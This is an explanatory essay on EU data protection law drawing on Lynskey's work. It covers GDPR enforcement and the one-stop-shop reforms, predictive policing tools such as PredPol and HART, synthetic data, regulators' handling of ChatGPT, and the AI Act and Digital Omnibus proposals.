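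Authorities need to save time. The Irish authority received 910 complaints in 2013 and about three times as many between May and December 2018, after the GDPR took effect. In a questionnaire that Lynskey cited in 2023, 82% of authorities said they lacked the resources to do their work, and Yang and Yan still noted the shortage in 2026. The variety of people and organisations they regulate adds to the work. An energy regulator deals mainly with energy companies, while a data protection authority deals with advertising networks, police forces, charities and people with smart doorbells. In 2019 the Irish authority had to reassure the General Post Office that keeping public bins outside its building did not break the GDPR.

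But the GDPR gives authorities limited discretion. They may rank complaints by risk but may not ignore the low-ranking ones, because they must investigate each "to the extent appropriate". They also seem to be expected to take formal action against significant infringements, and the GDPR mentions amicable settlement only once, in a non-binding recital about local disputes.

There is also no good evidence that gentle enforcement protects people better. The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and in 2021–2022 its regulator handled about 40,000 complaints and issued four GDPR fines, worth £663,000 in total. It did not fine two police forces that had secretly recorded more than 200,000 phone calls, some of them with victims of crime. Few fines could also mean that most organisations comply, so Lynskey relies more on the police case and on a 2022 review of 26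 empirical studies, which concluded that non-compliance with the GDPR and a similar Californian law was widespread. One finding was that 85% of Europe's most visited websites kept tracking users who had opted out.

Discretion is also unfair if nobody knows how an authority uses it. The police forces were not fined, while authorities elsewhere fined individuals over where they had put their security cameras. Lynskey wants the European Data Protection Board to work out open criteria for flexible enforcement, which it could do without new legislation. She also suggests that legislators may need to reconsider which duties apply to which controllers. She argues that the aims of broad and effective protection are in tension, but does not claim to have shown that the law's breadth makes it ineffective.

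### The one-stop-shop

Some of the GDPR's weaknesses have little to do with its breadth. Gentile and Lynskey (2022) examine how authorities handle cross-border cases in *Deficient by Design?*. Under the one-stop-shop, the authority of the country where a company has its main EU establishment leads the case. For many large technology companies, this is Ireland. The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, such as those in countries where many affected people live. If one of them raises a "relevant and reasoned" objection and the lead authority rejects it, the European Data Protection Board settles the dispute by a two-thirds majority, and its ruling binds the authorities.

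Critics usually blame the Irish authority for slow enforcement. An Irish parliamentary committee reported in 2021 that it had issued only four decisions in the 196 cases it led. Gentile and Lynskey agree that national authorities could do more, but they find four flaws that would remain under a more energetic leader:

- National procedures differ, so the lead authority may demand further proof that a complaint is admissible after another authority has already accepted it.
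- The lead authority has far more influence than the others, although in principle they are equals.
- The people who complain have no guaranteed right to take part in the lead authority's proceedings, and may have to sue abroad to challenge the result.
- Authorities follow different strategies, and one that settles a complaint amicably may never produce a draft decision to which the others can object.

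The Twitter case shows how much the lead authority's influence matters. The Irish authority opened an inquiry on its own initiative and confined it to the rules on reporting data breaches. Other authorities thought Twitter had broken further rules, including those on keeping data secure, but the inquiry had not produced enough material for the Board to decide the point. The German side suggested a fine of between €7.3 million and €22 million, but the Irish authority imposed €450,000. The Board was firmer in the next dispute, over WhatsApp, and the WhatsApp fine rose fourfold to €225 million. This supports the claim that authorities could fix part of the problem by using their existing powers better.

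Gentile and Lynskey also prefer this remedy. They want the Board to send inadequate investigations back, even if the lead authority has to start again. If cooperation still fails, the Commission could take a member state to court over its authority's conduct, and the Court of Justice could develop a principle of equality between authorities. They rank common procedural legislation last. They are wary of handing cross-border cases to a central EU body because companies might find it easier to capture and it would be further from the people who complain.

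In November 2025 the EU nevertheless legislated. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2518* (2025) deals with several of the flaws. It lists what a complaint must contain, and if the authority that first receives a complaint finds it admissible, the lead authority is bound by that finding. The lead authority must send the others an early summary of the case, including its intended scope, and they can comment before the investigation has gone far. If they cannot agree on the scope of a case that began with a complaint, the Board decides. Complainants can respond in writing to the preliminary findings. Every complaint must end in a decision that someone can challenge in court. The lead authority has 15 months to produce a draft decision, and it can extend this deadline once, by up to 12 months, in complex cases.

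These are improvements, but the rule on scope disputes would not have covered the Twitter inquiry, which did not start from a complaint. A step taken after its time limit remains valid, although a court must consider the delay when it decides whether an authority has failed to handle a complaint. The lead authority keeps its role, including the choice of fine, and national law still governs whatever the regulation does not harmonise. The regulation also does not address who counts as a controller. The new rules apply only from 2 April 2027, as the law firm Arthur Cox (2025) points out, and the new investigation procedures will not cover cases already under way.

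### Gentile's rejoinder

Giulia Gentile, Lynskey's co-author on the one-stop-shop, has since defended the law against its critics in *The (In)Effectiveness of EU Data Protection*. She argues that many criticisms of data protection mirror a wider movement against human rights. Opponents of human rights complain that these rights are too broad, too expensive to enforce and too easy for private companies to co-opt, and they treat particular failures as proof that the whole project has failed. Gentile finds the same patterns in complaints about the "law of everything" and in how critics use *GC*. She concedes that many of the criticisms are valuable but wants readers to filter them, and she thinks it would be "short-sighted" to limit the law's reach while technology companies hold so much power. The right to data protection at least lets people and regulators scrutinise those companies.

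This only partly answers Lynskey. An argument can resemble a hostile one and still be correct. A student society, for example, cannot delete data it does not hold. Gentile also does not distinguish the definition of personal data from the duties of controllers. Lynskey defends the wide definition and asks only whether all controllers should have the same duties. Relieving the society of some duties would not weaken anybody's rights against Meta.

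Gentile is more persuasive when she warns against generalising from failures. *GC* was one ruling about an unusual service, and in *Russmedia* the Court enforced the same ban in advance. Her warning also matters for reform, because governments that want a weaker law can use the argument that a narrower one would work better. She cites a British bill, since abandoned, that barely mentioned fundamental rights and in her view reduced data protection to a set of procedures. Lynskey's proposal would be easier to distinguish from such plans if she specified which duties small controllers should lose, but the 2023 article leaves that to legislators.

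## Predictive policing, synthetic data and generative AI under data protection law

A police force that can get around data protection rules may do a great deal of harm. In *Criminal justice profiling and EU data protection law* (2019), Lynskey examined how well the law protects people from predictive policing, the use of data analysis to forecast crime. She called the protection "at best, precarious".

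### Predictive policing

Some tools, such as PredPol, predict where crime will happen. Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles developed PredPol from methods used in earthquake science. A burglary makes another burglary nearby more likely for a while, much as an earthquake makes aftershocks more likely. PredPol used only the type, place and time of past crimes. When Lynskey wrote, more than sixty American police departments and Kent Police in England had adopted it.

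Other tools make predictions about individuals. Durham's police force and statisticians at Cambridge built the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) from about 104,000 records of people being taken into custody. It estimated a suspect's risk of reoffending from 34 predictors, 29 of them about past offences. People with a moderate score could join a rehabilitation programme. The tool was 62.8% accurate, and its designers had deliberately made it more likely to overestimate risk than to underestimate it. They acknowledged that if officers treated the score as decisive, critics could object that it classed too many low- and medium-risk people as high-risk.

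Police work of this kind usually falls under the Law Enforcement Directive, a companion law to the GDPR, which applies only if the police are processing personal data. HART's inputs and scores are clearly personal data, since they concern a known suspect. PredPol's records name nobody, but Lynskey thinks they are probably personal data too. Police use them to decide how to treat the people in an area, which may be enough for the data to "relate to" those people. The people may also be identifiable. In *Breyer* (2016), the Court of Justice held that a visitor's IP address could be personal data for a German government website, even though only the visitor's internet provider could connect it to a name. The court's reason was that the government had legal ways to get the name after a cyberattack. Police investigating a burglary could similarly match its time and place with camera footage or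 phone records.

She says only "probably" because of an earlier case, *YS* (2014). Three people who had applied for residence in the Netherlands asked to see the legal analysis in their files. The Court held that the analysis was not their personal data, partly because they could not check it for accuracy and have it corrected, as they could a date of birth. Lynskey thinks the Court reasoned in the wrong order, since it should decide whether the law applies before asking which rights make sense. The Court reasoned differently in *Nowak*, the case about exam answers, but did not clearly overrule *YS*, so residents of a supposed crime hotspot would struggle to work out which ruling governs PredPol.

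If the directive does apply, its Article 11 bans decisions based solely on automated processing that have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them. Its wording is stricter than that of Article 22 of the GDPR, which is framed as a right and allows such decisions with a person's explicit consent or where a contract makes them necessary. But a government can avoid the ban by passing a law that authorises the decisions. That law must contain safeguards, but the only one the directive specifies is the right to have a human intervene. The GDPR adds a right to put one's case and a right to contest the decision.

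Police can avoid the ban even more easily by involving an officer. HART only advised custody officers, so the decision was not "solely" automated if the officers used their own judgment. Lynskey argues that if officers follow the score to avoid responsibility for a risky choice, the decision is automated in practice, but a court would have to find out how they made it. She also doubts whether the stigma of living in a hotspot affects any one resident enough to trigger the ban.

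According to the campaign group Big Brother Watch, HART's postcode data came partly from the data broker Experian, whose categories included "Asian Heritage". Experian's profiling falls under the GDPR, while the police's use of it falls under the directive. The directive prohibits profiling that discriminates on the basis of sensitive data, even if a law authorises it. This prohibition may be the most promising ground for challenging HART, as Lynskey thinks the postcode categories discriminate at least indirectly.

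Her argument about the ban is convincing, but she expressly leaves aside the directive's general principles, including fairness and purpose limitation. A claimant who cannot show that a decision was solely automated might still win under one of those principles. She ends by raising a more basic question from other scholars, which is whether anyone should build these systems at all.

### What has changed since 2019

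Under the Court's later judgment in *SCHUFA* (2023), organisations can less easily avoid the GDPR's version of the ban by adding a human to the process. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and the lender had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency would not have to explain the score, and the lender could not explain it because it would not know how the agency had reached it. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition, so it applies even if people do not invoke it.

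Under the reasoning in *SCHUFA*, a HART score would itself count as the decision wherever officers relied on it heavily. That would answer much of Lynskey's objection about token human involvement, although someone would still have to prove that officers relied on the score that heavily. However, *SCHUFA* concerns the GDPR, so a court would have to extend its reasoning to the similar wording in the police directive. Even then, governments can authorise automated decisions by law.

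In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused someone a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court held that people refused in this way can demand an intelligible explanation of how their data was used to reach the result, and that a mathematical formula is not enough. If the company claims trade secrecy, it must show the disputed information to the authority or the court, which then decides how much to disclose. The ruling is based on a GDPR provision, and the police directive has no matching provision. Lynskey had already noted that the directive contains no explicit duty to tell people about automated decisions, so suspects may still learn less about their scores than people subject to commercial credit checks.

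Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or on an assessment of their personality. The word "solely" limits this ban too. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime, and a police force could argue that a tool like HART, used on people under arrest, is such a system. PredPol would fall outside the ban because it predicted places. British police are no longer subject to new EU law, so none of these changes would help the people HART scored.

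### Synthetic data

A company can also make predictions about people from data that do not describe any real person. *Synthetic Data* (Gal and Lynskey, 2023), published in the *Iowa Law Review* in 2024, deals with artificially generated data that are useful for analysis. Michal Gal is a law professor at the University of Haifa.

Gal and Lynskey distinguish three ways to make synthetic data, which the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin summarises. A developer can transform real data, for instance into a new dataset with similar statistics. A second method sets two neural networks against each other. One generates artificial records, and the other is trained on real records to detect the fakes, until it no longer can. The third method simulates all the data from rules, as DeepMind did when its system learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Artificial data can be very cheap. Gal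 and Lynskey quote an entrepreneur who put the cost of an artificial labelled image at six cents, against six dollars for one from a labelling service.

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, so a company might hope to avoid it by replacing its customers' records with artificial ones. This makes it harder to find out who was in the original dataset, but it can also remove people's legal protection. Gal and Lynskey argue that a convincing replica of data about real people can threaten their rights as much as the original can.

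They illustrate this with a woman called Ann. If data about other people show that a high-fat diet raises the risk of heart disease, and Ann belongs to a community that eats such a diet, someone can infer that her risk is higher. Suppose a health insurer makes that inference with synthetic data. A hospital generates fictional patients from its real records, preserving the link between diet and heart disease. The insurer trains a model on the fictional patients, enters what it knows about Ann's community, and raises her premium. Ann was never a patient at the hospital, and the insurer has never seen a real patient's file.

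Ann still has some protection. The hospital processed personal data when it generated the fictional patients, and the insurer processes Ann's when it applies the model to her. The risk score is about her, and under *SCHUFA* she might be able to challenge an automated decision based on it. But she has no obvious right to inspect the fictional patients or to object to their use in training, though an error in their data could cost her money. *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law* (Cofone, Strandburg and Tilmes, 2025) makes a similar point about hiring. An employer that trains its software on invented CVs must still give it a real applicant's CV, and the inference can be just as intrusive.

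Lynskey has gone further and disputed that synthetic data fall outside the law. At a University of Cambridge seminar, according to the summary by CIPIL, the law faculty's centre for intellectual property and information law, she set out to refute the claims that synthetic data are not personal data and that they make decisions more accurate and fair. *Nowak* supports her argument against the first claim, because under that judgment information can relate to a person through its purpose or effect. On that reading, the fictional patients might become personal data when the insurer uses them to set Ann's premium. Lynskey takes the same flexible approach to data about a car's performance, but it is uncertain whether a court would accept it for a training dataset that has a slight effect on each of thousands of customers.

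Synthetic data may also fail to be anonymous for technical reasons. Ganev and De Cristofaro (2026), in *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation*, point out that releasing either the dataset or the model that generated it can put privacy at risk, but that regulators and companies mostly examine only the dataset. Cofone and colleagues add that people with rare combinations of characteristics are the most exposed, because a synthetic record based on only a few real people may closely resemble one of them.

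The claim about fairness depends on what the developer assumes. Amazon once trained a recruitment tool on past applicants' CVs, most of them from men, and it learned to mark down CVs that mentioned, for example, a women's football team. Adding fictional women might correct this, but somebody has to decide what a promising woman's CV looks like. Gal and Lynskey classify the methods by how much real data lies behind an artificial dataset. Cofone and colleagues argue that the developer's assumptions matter at least as much. This is a useful correction, since a dataset can look complete because a developer has filled its gaps with guesses. The ICO, the British regulator, warns in its guidance *Synthetic data* that bias in the original data carries over, and tells organisations to check for it when they use artificial data for decisions with consequences for people.

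More accurate predictions can also harm people. Gal and Lynskey say such predictions leave people less room to change and make them easier to exploit. They therefore want the law to focus more on how organisations use data and what happens to people as a result, and less on how organisations collected the data and whether anybody consented. They also want it to address harm to groups. One suggestion is a "throttling metric", which would limit an algorithm where its precision threatens other values. They acknowledge that a wider law could make data much less useful, and leave open where the balance should lie. Gilbert + Tobin objects that social welfare is a far vaguer test than whether data identify someone. That is a fair criticism of a rule that companies must apply every day, though *Breyer* and *YS* suggest that identifying personal data is not simple either.

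Synthetic data also complicate Lynskey's earlier work on data power. If a small company can generate the data it lacks, large collections of real data give less competitive advantage. Gal and Lynskey accept that some mergers would then be harmless and that the case for making companies share data would weaken. Companies would still have the power to profile people, and more of them might have it.

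### Generative AI

Chatbots drew public attention to the question of who can comply with the GDPR. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and ChatGPT went offline there for about a month. OMFIF's *What does artificial intelligence mean for data privacy?* (2023) lists the grounds as inaccurate results, lack of a lawful basis and mishandling of children's data. Future of Privacy Forum's *Why data protection legislation offers a powerful tool for regulating AI* notes that the first existential legal challenges to large language models came under data protection law. Lynskey wrote in *Complete and effective data protection* that the law had acted as "a first brake" on generative AI that violates fundamental rights.

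In the same article she warned that the responsibilities formula, which softened the ban for Google Search, might reward companies for building products that cannot comply, perhaps including ChatGPT. The Italian case gives some support to both remarks, because the law slowed OpenAI down but the way ChatGPT works also affected what the authority could get. OpenAI added privacy notices, age checks and a way for people to object to the use of their data for training. It also told the authority that correcting false statements about people was technically impossible for the time being, and offered to delete the information instead. The authority let the service resume on that basis.

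In May 2024 the European Data Protection Board's taskforce on ChatGPT rejected the excuse in principle, saying that companies cannot rely on technical impossibility to justify breaking the GDPR. The regulation requires them to consider data protection when they design a product. The taskforce accepted that a developer copying huge numbers of web pages can hardly examine each item, but expected it to filter out special category data during and after collection. This is stricter than the treatment of Google Search, because the developer has to act before anybody complains.

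The Board's December 2024 opinion on AI models is more accommodating about the legal basis. It accepts that developers may sometimes train on personal data without consent if they have a legitimate interest, need the data and do not override people's rights. It also says that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that unlawful training may make later use of the model unlawful. Developers therefore cannot assume that their obligations end when training ends.

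The Court's reasoning about Google would also fit a chatbot less well, because an AI developer chooses which pages to copy and trains its own product on them. After *Russmedia*, the difficulty of checking in advance is a weak excuse. Lynskey's warning identifies a real incentive, but the regulators' stated position goes against it. The problem is more likely to be what they accept once a popular product is on the market.

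### The AI Act and the Digital Omnibus

Lynskey does not appear to have published an assessment of the AI Act. The Act leaves the GDPR in force and works more like product safety law. Before selling a high-risk system, such as one for recruitment or credit scoring, the developer has to manage its risks, check the quality of the training data and make human oversight possible. The EU is introducing these rules in stages. Most of these duties depend on what the system is for, whereas duties under the GDPR depend on whether somebody processes personal data. An employer could therefore break the GDPR by using a recruitment tool that passes every check under the AI Act, for example if the employer had no legal basis for using it on applicants.

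The Commission's November 2025 text of the Digital Omnibus would change the GDPR's definition of personal data. Information would not be personal data for an organisation that has no means it is reasonably likely to use to identify the person, even if another organisation could identify them. The Commission presents this as a summary of recent case law, chiefly a September 2025 ruling that data with names replaced by codes are not always personal data for everyone. In a joint opinion in February 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor urged legislators to reject the new definition, arguing that it goes beyond the case law and would significantly narrow the concept of personal data. They also objected to letting the Commission specify when coded data stop being personal.

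The text confirms that developers may rely on legitimate interests to train AI, and gives people an unconditional right to object. The regulators thought the confirmation unnecessary because the Board had already said that developers can sometimes rely on legitimate interests. A new exception for special category data would make a bigger difference. Developers would have to try to avoid collecting such data and remove any they find, but if removal took disproportionate effort, they could instead keep the data and prevent them from appearing in the system's output. The exception would answer Lynskey's complaint that the responsibilities formula has no basis in legislation. But developers would still have the incentive she worries about, because making data harder to remove from a model would strengthen their claim to the exception.

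The Commission would also relax the rule on automated decisions. A company could treat such a decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it. An online lender could then more easily justify automatic refusals, and *SCHUFA* would protect applicants less, because a score that counts as a decision could more often be lawful.

Two years before these proposals, Lynskey wanted to keep the definition of personal data broad and reconsider the duties the law imposes. The Omnibus would instead narrow the definition for everyone, including the largest companies. An advertising company that knows people only by their device codes might argue that it holds no personal data, though it can still profile them and influence what they buy.

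A separate Commission proposal from May 2025 comes closer to her idea of revisiting duties. It would exempt organisations with fewer than 750 employees from keeping certain records, unless their processing is likely to put people at high risk. That exception matters in cases like the fitness app, where the number of employees is a poor guide to risk.
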